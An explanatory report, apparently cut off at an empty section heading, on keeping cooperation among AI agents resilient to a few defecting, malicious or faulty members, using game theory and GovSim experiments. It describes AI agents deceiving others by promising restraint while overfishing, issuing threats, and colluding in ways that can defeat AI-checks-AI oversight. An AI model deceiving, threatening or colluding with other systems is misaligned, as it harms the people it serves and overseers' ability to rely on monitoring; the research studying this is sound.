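# Keeping cooperation among AI agents resilient to a minority of bad actors

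## Mixed-motive interaction and how cooperation can arise

A mixed-motive interaction is one in which the participants' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, neighbours who share a well each gain if the others take only their share, but each could gain more by taking extra while the others hold back. AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions with little human direction, now enter such interactions on behalf of different people and companies. It is harder to keep a group of agents cooperating when a few of them defect (act for their own benefit at the group's expense), lie or malfunction than to get a group to cooperate when all its members are willing.

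*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places mixed-motive interactions between pure common interest and pure conflict. In pure common interest, whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's. Robots that clear a warehouse for a single owner come close to this. They can get in each other's way, but none has a reason to cheat. In pure conflict, as in chess, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Most interactions fall in between. If two players have two actions each and rank the outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by siding together.

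### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, A and B, each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore A's dominant action, meaning that it gives A a higher payoff whatever B does. The same is true for B, so two players who care only about their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

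Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. A social dilemma generalizes this structure to any number of players, where each player does better by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

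The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, then at the RAND Corporation, tested the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Flood and Dresher thought the game counted against the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess.

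### The same problem in a group

Researchers usually study larger groups with the public goods game. Each player receives an endowment and chooses how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing:

payoff = (endowment − own contribution) + multiplier × total contributions / group size

The game is a social dilemma when the multiplier is greater than 1 but smaller than the group size. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) uses seven players, 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven share one pool, a contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the player who gave it. Each player therefore earns more by keeping the token, whatever the others do. The payoffs when every player gives either everything or nothing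 are as follows.

| Defectors among the seven | Each contributor gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.0 | – |
| 1 | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| 2 | 22.9 | 42.9 |
| 3 | 18.3 | 38.3 |
| 7 | – | 20.0 |

With three defectors, the four remaining contributors each get less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed. The number of defectors it takes to cause this loss depends heavily on the multiplier. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) sets up a game for ten agents with a multiplier of 5, so half of each token returns to its giver. By the same arithmetic, contributors in that game still get more than 20 tokens even if seven of the ten agents defect. Both games are public goods games and social dilemmas, but a minority of defectors does far more damage in the one with the lower multiplier, so a result from the game with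 the higher multiplier is weak evidence about the other.

Some dilemmas are about taking rather than giving. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, is a shared stock that is hard to exclude users from, and whatever one user takes is no longer there for the rest. *Coopshift* (2026) writes a player's payoff as its own extraction multiplied by a value that falls as total extraction rises. Suppose three users each extract 2 or 3 units, and each unit is worth 12 minus the total extracted. If all take 2, each earns 2 × (12 − 6) = 12. If one takes 3, it earns 15 and the others drop to 10. If all take 3, each earns 9. Taking 3 is dominant because it earns a user more whatever the others take, but all three earn less when everyone does it than when everyone takes 2.

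The biologist Garrett Hardin made this pattern famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons", in which herdsmen keep adding cattle to a shared pasture until they ruin it. Hardin argued for coercive restrictions. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom responded in *Governing the Commons* (1990) by documenting communities that had kept pastures and irrigation systems going for generations under rules that the users made and policed themselves. Her work is one of the main sources for the view that a group can get out of a dilemma by changing its rules rather than relying on more cooperative members.

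### Why repetition can make cooperation rational

Two self-interested players who meet only once in a prisoner's dilemma have no reason to cooperate. If they meet repeatedly, they may have one, because each can base its next move on what the other did before. The best-known strategy for this kind of cooperation, called direct reciprocity, is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

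Suppose that after every round there is another with probability *w*, and that A's partner plays tit-for-tat. A could do any of the following, using the payoffs in the first table:

- Cooperate always. A earns 3 per round, for an expected total of 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *w*).
- Defect always. A earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).
- Defect and cooperate by turns. A earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − *w*²).

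Cooperating beats constant defection when *w* is above 1/2, and it beats alternation when *w* is above 2/3. No other plan beats the best of these three, so when *w* is at least 2/3, a pair of tit-for-tat players is in Nash equilibrium. At *w* = 0.9, cooperation earns a total of 30, constant defection 14 and alternation about 26. A selfish player does best by cooperating here, because a defection loses more in later rounds than it gains immediately.

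The calculation assumes that the players don't know which round will be the last. If both know that it is round 100, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Round 99 then has no later cooperation to protect, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even when the last round is unknown, constant defection by both players remains an equilibrium, since cooperating with someone who never cooperates earns 0 instead of 1. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible for selfish players, but not certain. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varies *w* by pitting language models against classic strategies in games with a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round, so that *w* is 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. With the payoffs used here, only 0.25 is too low for tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation.

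Tit-for-tat became famous through two tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Around 1980, he invited people to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these same payoffs, in which every program played every other. Tit-for-tat won the first tournament against 13 rivals, then won a second with 63 entries, most of them from people who knew the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to these properties: it never defects first, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, it is not designed to outscore its partner, and it is simple enough for others to understand.

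Tit-for-tat's win holds up, within limits. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the replays. But the field was friendly, and players cooperated in 75 percent of moves on average. When Knight and colleagues flipped one move in a hundred at random, cooperation fell to 65 percent and tit-for-tat lost its lead. It also missed the top 16 in a field of 272 strategies with no random flips.

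If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections until another error breaks the pattern. Each then averages 2.5 points per round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Variants that occasionally leave a defection unpunished can avoid this, but are a little easier to exploit.

Tit-for-tat therefore works on a bad actor that defects to raise its own payoff, provided the two players expect to meet again. It does not deter one that will accept a lower payoff to do harm, and it overreacts to one that defects by mistake. It also depends on having only two players. In a public goods game, the only way to retaliate is to stop contributing, which hurts the other contributors as much as the defector. If they retaliate in turn, a single defector can end cooperation across the whole group. This is why larger groups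 use tools that can target the defector, such as sanctions and reputation.

### The agents in the experiments

Experiments on cooperation use two kinds of AI agents. One kind is trained by reinforcement learning and has a policy, a rule with many adjustable numbers that turns what the agent observes into an action. Each time the agent acts and receives a reward, the training algorithm adjusts the numbers so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. After many repetitions, the policy reflects what was rewarded in that environment, so if defection was rewarded, the agent has probably learned to defect.

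An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions and writes the messages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model as taking the policy's place in the same loop, taking in a prompt and returning an answer. The set-up in *SODE* (2026) is typical. A fixed prompt gives the agent the rules and its role, each round adds the history so far, and the model replies with a single letter, C or D, which the surrounding program reads as its move. In the ten-agent public goods game described above, the prompt explains the payoffs, mentions that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high, and asks for a whole number from 0 to 20 with a reason of at most twelve words. In set-ups like these the model does not change between rounds, so it can draw only on its earlier training and the text in its prompt.

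Defection has different causes in reinforcement learners and LLM agents. A reinforcement learner's behaviour comes from the rewards of the game it trained on, while an LLM agent starts with habits from human writing and its developer's later training. These habits vary a great deal between models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that, under the same rules, Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, while o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are better evidence of how wide the range can be than of how current systems will behave.

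Cecilia Elena Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, points out that changing how a game is framed can also change what an LLM agent does, even if the payoffs stay the same. The classic games probably appear in the training data, so an agent that cooperates in a textbook prisoner's dilemma may be reproducing that data. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Her objections apply less to comparisons within one experiment, where the prompt stays fixed and only the number of defectors or the rule against them varies.

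The two sorts of agent are also becoming less distinct. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) further trains language models by reinforcement learning in social dilemmas. Such an agent has both the habits of a language model and an incentive to exploit whatever the game rewards.

### A field of its own, and cooperation nobody wants

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* made the case for treating cooperation as a distinct goal of AI research. In it, Dafoe and colleagues complained that machine learning had put too much effort into games of pure conflict, such as Go and two-player poker. They defined the new field as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Alignment is the separate problem of making an AI system pursue what its user wants. Cooperative AI takes each agent's preferences as given and studies how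 agents that answer to different people can cooperate. A summary of the same title from GovAI, the research centre where Dafoe worked, credits the paper with the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation.

That foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by what the agents want and whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. In one of the paper's experiments, two language models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. One had been fine-tuned on American rules, which say to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which say left. They failed in 31 of 40 trials, while models without this fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40. The paper defines conflict broadly, as any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction that could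 have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. This includes the overgrazed pasture and most of the failures that a few bad actors can cause. Aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict, because the users' interests may clash.

The remaining failure is collusion, which Hammond and colleagues define as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Adaptive pricing software spread among German petrol stations from 2017. In the study they cite, stations' margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors and by 9 percent across all markets with more than one. This strongly suggests the programs had learned to keep prices up together, possibly without anyone intending it. Collusion can also defeat safety measures, because using one AI system to check another is worthless if the two cooperate.

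Whether cooperation deserves protection thus depends on who is outside the group and how much it harms them. The same methods protect it whether or not it harms them. In a cartel, for example, sellers who answer every price cut with another are playing tit-for-tat, but customers benefit when a member defects and sells at a lower price.

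## Specifying the bad actors and measuring resilience

Calling a group resilient means little without specifying what it has to withstand and what it has to keep. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) reviews how fields from ecology to economics use the word "resilience". Each field identifies something that is resilient, a disruption, and a response such as resisting or recovering. In this report, the disruption is a few members who harm the group's cooperation, possibly for quite different reasons.

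### Why a participant does harm

An agent that contributes nothing to a common pool looks the same from outside whether it is greedy, hostile or broken, but the cause determines whether incentives can change its behaviour. In the seven-player public goods game described earlier, a player gains 0.77 by keeping a token instead of contributing it. A fine of 0.80 for each token kept would stop an agent that defects only for its own gain.

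A malicious agent also values the harm it does to others. Each token it keeps deprives the other six players of 1.37 in total. If it values their loss as much as its own gain, the fine has to exceed 2.14 to deter it, and if it values their loss ten times as much, the fine has to exceed about 14.5. In *When Selfish Meets Evil*, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) assume that malicious players ignore incentives, so the only defenses are to keep them out or limit the damage they can do. That assumption is safer when nobody knows how much an attacker would pay.

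A fine won't correct a faulty agent that can't work out what it is doing wrong, although it may give the agent's owner a reason to repair it. Faults of this kind have been common among LLM agents. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, language models share resources such as a fishery or a pasture. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and most failures came from an inability to reason about the long-term effects of extraction. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) gives four LLM agents a shared energy reserve and tells each to maintain its own electricity supply. They aren't told to preserve the reserve, but they will need it later, so an agent that helps to empty it works against its own goal. Better foresight is more likely to help such an agent than a penalty is.

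Colluding agents coordinate their deviations. Self-interested colluders still respond to incentives, but the penalty must exceed their combined gain, because the others can compensate a member who loses. One operator may also run several agents and not care which of them earns the money.

Some cooperators start to defect only after they see others do it. Incentives can keep them cooperating, as can evidence that most of the group still cooperates. A specification should count as bad actors only the participants who would do harm regardless of what others do, and treat later defections by others as part of the result. Otherwise, a group that starts with one defector and ends with five would seem to have failed against five bad actors instead of one.

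### What else to fix

The specification also needs to include the number of bad actors. "Any two of the seven" is a harder requirement than "agents 3 and 5", because the group must be able to cope with losing the two members it needs most. The bad actors' formal powers matter as much as their number. All GovSim agents have the same role and the same extraction rights, whereas *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the right to take everything left in the shared pool. A single bad actor in that position can do more damage than several ordinary ones.

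What the bad actors can see and send also matters. They may or may not know the others' past moves, or the rule the group uses to detect them. They may be able to lie about their own actions, accuse others, or talk to one another privately. In the game Moscibroda and colleagues analyse, the malicious players do all their damage by falsely claiming to have taken a precaution.

A bad actor may also adapt. A bot that always picks the nearest apple can't change tactics when the others learn to block it, so success against the bot is weak evidence of success against an attacker that studies the defence. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) argues that testing a protocol against attacks its designer has thought of is never enough, and asks for a proof that covers every strategy within the stated limits. Such a proof is feasible for a protocol with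 exact rules, but much harder for a conversation among language models. The attacker's aim may also be unknown. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) handles this by modelling a continuous range of attacker types, each with its own objective.

A usable specification for the public goods game might allow any two of the seven agents to be self-interested or malicious. Those two could see every past contribution, send any message, coordinate, and change tactics each round. The other five would still have to average at least 22 tokens a round over 100 rounds.

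### Guarantees against coalitions and arbitrary players

A Nash equilibrium covers only one deviator at a time. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, extended it to coalitions. Let σ be the joint plan that the players are supposed to follow and u_i the expected payoff of player i. The plan is k-resilient if, for every coalition C of at most k players, every alternative plan τ_C for that coalition, and every member i of C,

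u_i(σ_C, σ_−C) ≥ u_i(τ_C, σ_−C)

where σ_−C is the original plan for everyone outside C. With k = 1, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With larger k it is very demanding, because it rules out any deviation that benefits even one member of the coalition, including deviations by which the other members lose. Abraham and colleagues chose this strict version because one player may control the rest, for example by hijacking their computers, or may buy their help.

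Universal defection in the seven-player game is 1-resilient, since nobody gains by contributing alone. It is not 2-resilient, because if one member of a pair contributes its 20 tokens, it ends up with 4.6 and its partner with 24.6, where each would otherwise have 20. The partner's gain is enough to violate the condition.

The condition covers only the payoffs of the players who deviate. For the payoffs of everyone else, Abraham and colleagues defined t-immunity. A plan is t-immune if, for every set T of at most t players, every plan τ_T they might follow, and every player i outside T,

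u_i(σ_−T, τ_T) ≥ u_i(σ)

Up to t players can then do anything, for any reason, without leaving the others worse off than if everyone had kept to the plan. Abraham and colleagues wanted this second guarantee because real participants often don't respond to incentives as expected. For example, a self-interested user of the file-sharing network Gnutella had no reason to share files. Almost 70 percent of users shared none, yet the most active 1 percent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

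Joseph Halpern's lecture slides, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, illustrate the difference between resilience and immunity with a bargaining game. Each agent gets 2 if everyone stays. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is k-resilient for every k smaller than the group, because agents who leave together get 1 instead of 2 and so have no self-interested reason to go. But it isn't even 1-immune, because a single agent that leaves by mistake or out of spite reduces the payoff of everyone who stays from 2 to 0.

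Abraham and colleagues also combined the two. A plan is (k,t)-robust if no member of a coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating, whatever up to t other players do. They showed that this is achievable in secret sharing, where each player holds a piece of a secret and enough pieces together reveal it. A selfish player would like to collect the others' pieces and withhold its own, so most rounds in their protocol use dummy pieces, and nobody can tell in advance which round is real. A player that withholds its piece in a dummy round ends the game and never learns the secret. Suppose learning the secret along with everyone else is worth 1, learning it alone 3, and not learning it 0. A player then can't gain on average by withholding if the chance that a round is real is at most one in three. Cooperation is worthwhile because players don't know when cheating would work, as with an unknown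 last round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In most social dilemmas, full cooperation isn't immune. In the public goods game, for example, full contribution isn't 1-immune, because any player that withholds its tokens makes the others poorer. Universal defection is t-immune for every t, since a player that departs from it can only help the others. Immunity alone therefore doesn't indicate a good outcome, and a specification for a public goods game has to state a level of welfare and how much of it the group may lose.

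### Selfish and malicious players together

In distributed computing, a Byzantine participant is one that may do anything. Aiyer and colleagues combined this idea with self-interest in their Byzantine-altruistic-rational model, which they built for services such as shared backup, where users store one another's files. Altruistic nodes follow the protocol even when they would benefit from deviating. Rational nodes deviate if and only if doing so raises their net benefit, calculated from a known utility function. Byzantine nodes may be broken, hostile or pursuing a goal that nobody has modelled. The protocol must guarantee its stated properties to every node that isn't Byzantine.

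Older approaches handled either faulty nodes or selfish ones, but not both. Byzantine fault tolerance limits the number of nodes that may deviate, so it doesn't help when every node is tempted to. Models that assume purely selfish nodes may break down over a single faulty machine. The backup system that Aiyer and colleagues built needs no altruistic nodes, and tolerates any number of rational nodes and up to (n − 2)/3 Byzantine ones, close to the one-third limit known from Byzantine agreement. That allows one Byzantine node among seven, or 166 among the 500 students of a dormitory. The model counts colluding nodes as Byzantine even if they collude purely for gain, so a cartel of three counts as three toward the limit. This is cautious, but it ignores the fact that a cartel may still respond to a fine.

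Moscibroda and colleagues measured how much damage malicious players add. Let PoB(b) be the total cost to the selfish players in the worst equilibrium with b malicious players, divided by the lowest total cost that full collaboration could achieve. Then

price of malice = PoB(b) / PoB(0)

A price of malice above 1 means that malice makes things worse. In one example, each selfish computer in a grid either pays 1 for antivirus software or risks losing a larger sum to a virus that spreads between unprotected neighbours. Malicious computers falsely claim to have the software. If the selfish computers are unaware of them, the added damage grows with the square of the number of malicious computers, until the whole network is exposed. If the selfish computers know how many malicious ones there are and prepare for the worst, more of them buy the software, and the price of malice may fall below 1.

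The price of malice, however, uses an all-selfish group as its baseline, not a cooperating one. In a one-off public goods game, selfish players contribute nothing anyway, so a malicious player can't make matters worse and the price of malice is 1. A low price of malice may therefore mean only that there was no cooperation to destroy.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2024) study the problem in reinforcement learning in *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents*. An attacker may take over any subset of up to k of the n agents after training, so their k corresponds to the t of t-immunity. In their adversarially robust Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its own policy when it allows for such an attack. Nika and colleagues proved that this equilibrium exists in general-sum Markov games, which are multi-step games where the players' interests may conflict only partly. This is an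 advantage over k-resilience, which most games can't satisfy for coalitions of two or more agents. But the existence of an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that much cooperation survives the attack.

Finding the equilibrium is also hard because the number of possible attacks grows quickly. With up to two corrupted agents among seven, there are 29 possible combinations of corrupted agents, including none. With up to ten among 100, there are about 19 trillion. Training agents to treat all the others as enemies avoids having to consider each combination, but they may stop cooperating altogether. Nika and colleagues' practical method instead trains the agents and a simulated attacker against each other.

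### Rare invaders and permanent defectors

All these definitions fix the maximum number of bad actors in advance, but evolutionary game theory lets the number change. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, which rare newcomers can't displace once nearly everyone uses it. E(X, Y) denotes what strategy X earns against strategy Y. Strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy T, either E(S, S) > E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) > E(T, T). Strategies that earn more are assumed to spread, so the newcomers die out.

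In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 0.9 chance of another round, two tit-for-tat players earn an average of 30 points each. A constant defector earns 14 against tit-for-tat, which earns 9, and two constant defectors earn 10 each. If players meet at random, tit-for-tat earns more on average until defectors make up about 94 percent of the population, so a few defectors can't take over. Tit-for-tat still doesn't meet the formal definition of evolutionary stability, because unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much alongside it. Unconditional cooperators can therefore spread, which gives defectors someone to exploit.

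Now suppose that a fifth of the players always defect and their owners keep them running whatever they score. The tit-for-tat players average 25.8, which is 14 percent less than before. The defectors average only 13.2, but none of them are removed, so the loss continues. A test of invasion suits self-interested defectors, who switch to whichever strategy scores best, but it is of little use for malicious agents with a budget or faulty agents that nobody is monitoring.

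In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) had groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents harvest apples from six trees beside a bot that picked without restraint in every episode. A tree regrows fruit only while some is left on it. The researchers also removed apples at random, between one and three times per episode. The human groups stayed resilient whether or not they could talk to one another. The GPT-4 groups did worse as the removals became more severe, though less so when they could exchange messages. Because the bot was always there, the differences between episodes show the effect of the removals. The experiment doesn't separately estimate the bot's own effect, and GPT-4 is far behind current models.

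### Measuring what the group keeps

The simplest measure of resilience is welfare lost, but it depends on whose welfare is counted. With two defectors in the seven-player game, total earnings fall 11 percent, from 224 tokens to 200. The five contributors lose 29 percent, from 32.0 tokens to 22.9 each, while the defectors gain. Moscibroda and colleagues leave malicious players out of the total, which also makes sense here if the aim is to protect cooperators.

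Inequality shows who bears the loss, but is misleading on its own. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same, is 0.14 with two defectors but returns to 0 when all seven defect, even though everyone is poorer. Equality can also fall when a defence succeeds. In the apple experiment with people and GPT-4, it fell slightly when groups could communicate, probably because they kept the bot away from the trees.

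Survival time is the number of rounds before the resource collapses or cooperation drops below a stated level. It suits fisheries and pastures, where a collapse may be permanent. Recovery time is the time from a disruption until the group returns to, say, 95 percent of its usual performance. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "robustness" for continuing to function under small disturbances and "resilience" for recovering from larger ones. If a defector is permanent, the group may never recover unless it excludes or contains the defector, leaving no recovery time to measure.

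The cooperative resilience score combines several of these. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and it compares a disrupted run with a reference run. For each indicator, such as apples available or equality of consumption, let F be the total during the decline divided by the reference total for the same period, and G the same ratio for the recovery. If the disruption comes at time t, the decline lasts d and the recovery period lasts r, the score is

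(t + F × d + G × r) / (t + d + r)

Suppose a disruption comes after 20 rounds, and the group declines to 60 percent of the reference level for 10 rounds and then spends 30 rounds at 80 percent. The score is (20 + 6 + 24)/60, or 0.83. If the same disruption comes after 120 rounds, the score rises to 0.94, although the group has coped no better. Scores are therefore comparable only when the timing of the disruption is the same.

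The harmonic mean then combines the indicators, so that one bad result lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. Three indicators at 0.9 and one at 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.6.

In the 2024 tests, which agents did better depended on the kind of disruption. When Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues removed apples, agents trained by reinforcement learning generally scored higher than GPT-4 agents. When two greedy bots joined for a while and then left, the GPT-4 agents scored higher. They seemed to adjust once the bots had gone, while the trained agents went on harvesting as before. Each curve averages only five episodes, but the reversal is a good reason not to infer resilience to bad actors from resilience to a loss of resources.

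Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, used the score to train agents as well as to judge them. They ranked 500 recorded runs by resilience, inferred a reward that favoured the more resilient runs, and added it to each agent's reward for eating apples. In a test with four agents, the new agents ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents with the ordinary reward. The two groups' average resilience scores, 0.89 and 0.81, did not differ significantly. With some other versions of the reward, agents scored high on resilience but earned little because they were too cautious. The combined score can be similar for groups that collapse at very different rates, and high for a group that hardly uses its resource, so it is best reported beside the plain measures.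 The 2024 formula is the better one to use, because the 2026 paper prints F and G without the division that makes an undisturbed run score 1.

### A worked tolerance threshold

A tolerance threshold makes the result of such measurements easy to state. In the seven-player game, suppose each full contributor must get more than the 20 tokens it would have if nobody contributed. Using the payoffs given earlier, a contributor gets 22.9 tokens with two defectors but only 18.3 with three, so the threshold is two. In general, with n players, d defectors and multiplier m, a contributor gets m × (n − d)/n times its endowment, so d must be less than n × (1 − 1/m), whatever the endowment. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of test games for LLM agents, includes a version with the same multiplier but five players with 10 tokens each. Contributors get 12.8 tokens with one defector and 9.6 with two, so the threshold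 is one.

This threshold concerns material payoffs and does not predict what players will do. It is based on comparing the payoff from contributing with the payoff if nobody contributes, but a player deciding whether to contribute compares contributing with keeping its own tokens. Keeping them always earns 15.4 more, so a purely self-interested player in a one-off game contributes nothing even if nobody else defects. A player that cares about fairness may stop contributing at the first defector, and a committed altruist may continue even with six defectors.

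Predicting behaviour requires evidence of how players respond to one another. *M3-BENCH* records some of this evidence, including how strongly an agent's contributions follow those of others and how much it expects others to give. These responses can matter more than the payoffs. If two defectors discourage one of the five contributors from giving, the group has three defectors, and the payoffs of the remaining four contributors fall below 20 tokens each.

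## Finding out how a few bad actors end cooperation

Two groups with the same number of defectors can fail in different ways. A few bad actors may use up a shared resource while everyone else is still cooperating. They may discourage the others, who then stop contributing, or set an example that the others copy. If the group must agree before acting, they may stall the agreement. A remedy for one failure can be useless against another. A cap on catches, for example, protects a fishery from greedy users, but it won't bring back contributors who stopped giving because they feel exploited.

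### Depleting a shared resource

Much of the evidence on how LLM agents deplete shared resources comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishery version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately and simultaneously choose their catches. The program then publishes every agent's catch, and the agents talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, so the group can take half the stock each month without shrinking it, which is 50 tons from a full lake. A run lasts at most 12 months, and if the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

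Suppose that four agents share the lake. Three take 10 tons a month and the fourth takes 30.

| Month | Stock at the start | Total catch | Fish left | Stock after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 (they want 60) | 0 | 0 |

The decline speeds up because every missing ton would have become two by the next month. Even a small excess eventually empties the lake. If the fourth agent took 21 tons a month, one more than was sustainable, the stock would fall from 100 tons to 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38, and the agents would empty the lake in the sixth month.

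The greedy agent also loses. It gets at most 90 tons by taking 30 a month before the collapse, while taking 20 a month would have brought it 240 tons over the year and left the lake full. A self-interested defector that plans ahead would take only what the others leave, at least until the last month. An agent that empties the lake in the third month is either shortsighted or malicious.

The other three can save the lake only by catching much less themselves. After one month of this, they would have to catch nothing for a month to let it refill, and then take only 6.7 tons each while the fourth agent kept taking 30. If the fourth agent took more than 50 tons, they could not save the lake even by catching nothing. When agents can only talk and limit their own catches, their restraint ends up sustaining the defector's larger catch.

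Discussion can sometimes restrain a bad actor. Piatti and colleagues gave groups of four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a pattern, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch when it arrived, then cut back in later months after discussions with the others. Overall, though, adding the newcomer did harm. The resource lasted all 12 months in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 of 15 in ordinary groups, and the average survival time fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. The difference of three runs is small, and the ordinary groups already failed nearly half the time.

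In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) used a bad actor that was harder to talk round. They made one of four GovSim agents uncooperative and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, plan its moves. The planner wrote five month-by-month plans, threw out any that broke the rules, and picked the one that scored best on criteria such as gain and persuasiveness. It then revised the plan every month in response to what the others had said and done. The plans followed six strategies:

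- Greedy exploitation takes more than a fair share every month.
- Deception promises restraint while planning to overfish.
- Threats demand a large catch, for example by warning that the agent will empty the lake if anyone objects.
- Punishment cooperates until someone exceeds a limit, and then overfishes in retaliation.
- First-mover advantage takes a lot early, so that the others have to accept worse terms.
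- Panic buying overfishes out of fear that the others are about to.

The survival times below are averages in months, and the last column also averages over the six strategies.

| Model | All four cooperative | One of four uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
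| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

One uncooperative agent in four cut the average survival time by half or more in the two GPT models, the only models that lasted 12 rounds without one. Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarise the results as a fall from 12 rounds to between 1 and 7, but this oversimplifies them. Mistral-7B collapsed in the first round with or without the uncooperative agent, so its runs are not evidence about bad actors. A fifth of the GPT-5-mini runs also lasted to the end despite the uncooperative agent.

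Greedy exploitation and first-mover advantage ended cooperation fastest. Groups lasted longer against deception, and longest against punishment, which starts only after someone else breaks the limit. Punishment can still do harm if the limit is too low. In one sample plan, the agent switches permanently to taking 40 tons a month once anyone takes more than 8, although four agents could safely take 12.5 each.

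The three cooperative agents could see past catches, argue, and change their own catches, but they could not fine the uncooperative agent, cap its catch or expel it. Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not test any defences. The experiment therefore measures the damage one unrestrained agent can do, and a group with enforceable rules might lose much less.

Depletion shows up in the rate of use before the stock looks low. After the first month of the worked example, the lake still holds 80 tons, which looks healthy, but the agents have already caught 60 tons when only 50 was sustainable. *Draining the Energy Commons* reports a similar sequence in groups without a planted bad actor. Under the worst scarcity tested, the agents' total requests per round over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the most the reserve could regenerate in a round. Between rounds 5 and 7, the reserve dropped below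 the level at which it regenerates fastest, and recovery is harder below that level.

Comparing total use with regeneration gives early warning of overuse, whatever the cause, but it can't distinguish one greedy agent from four shortsighted ones. Telling them apart requires a record of each agent's use. GovSim publishes this record, but the agents in the energy experiment could not see one another's withdrawals.

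### Discouraging the other contributors

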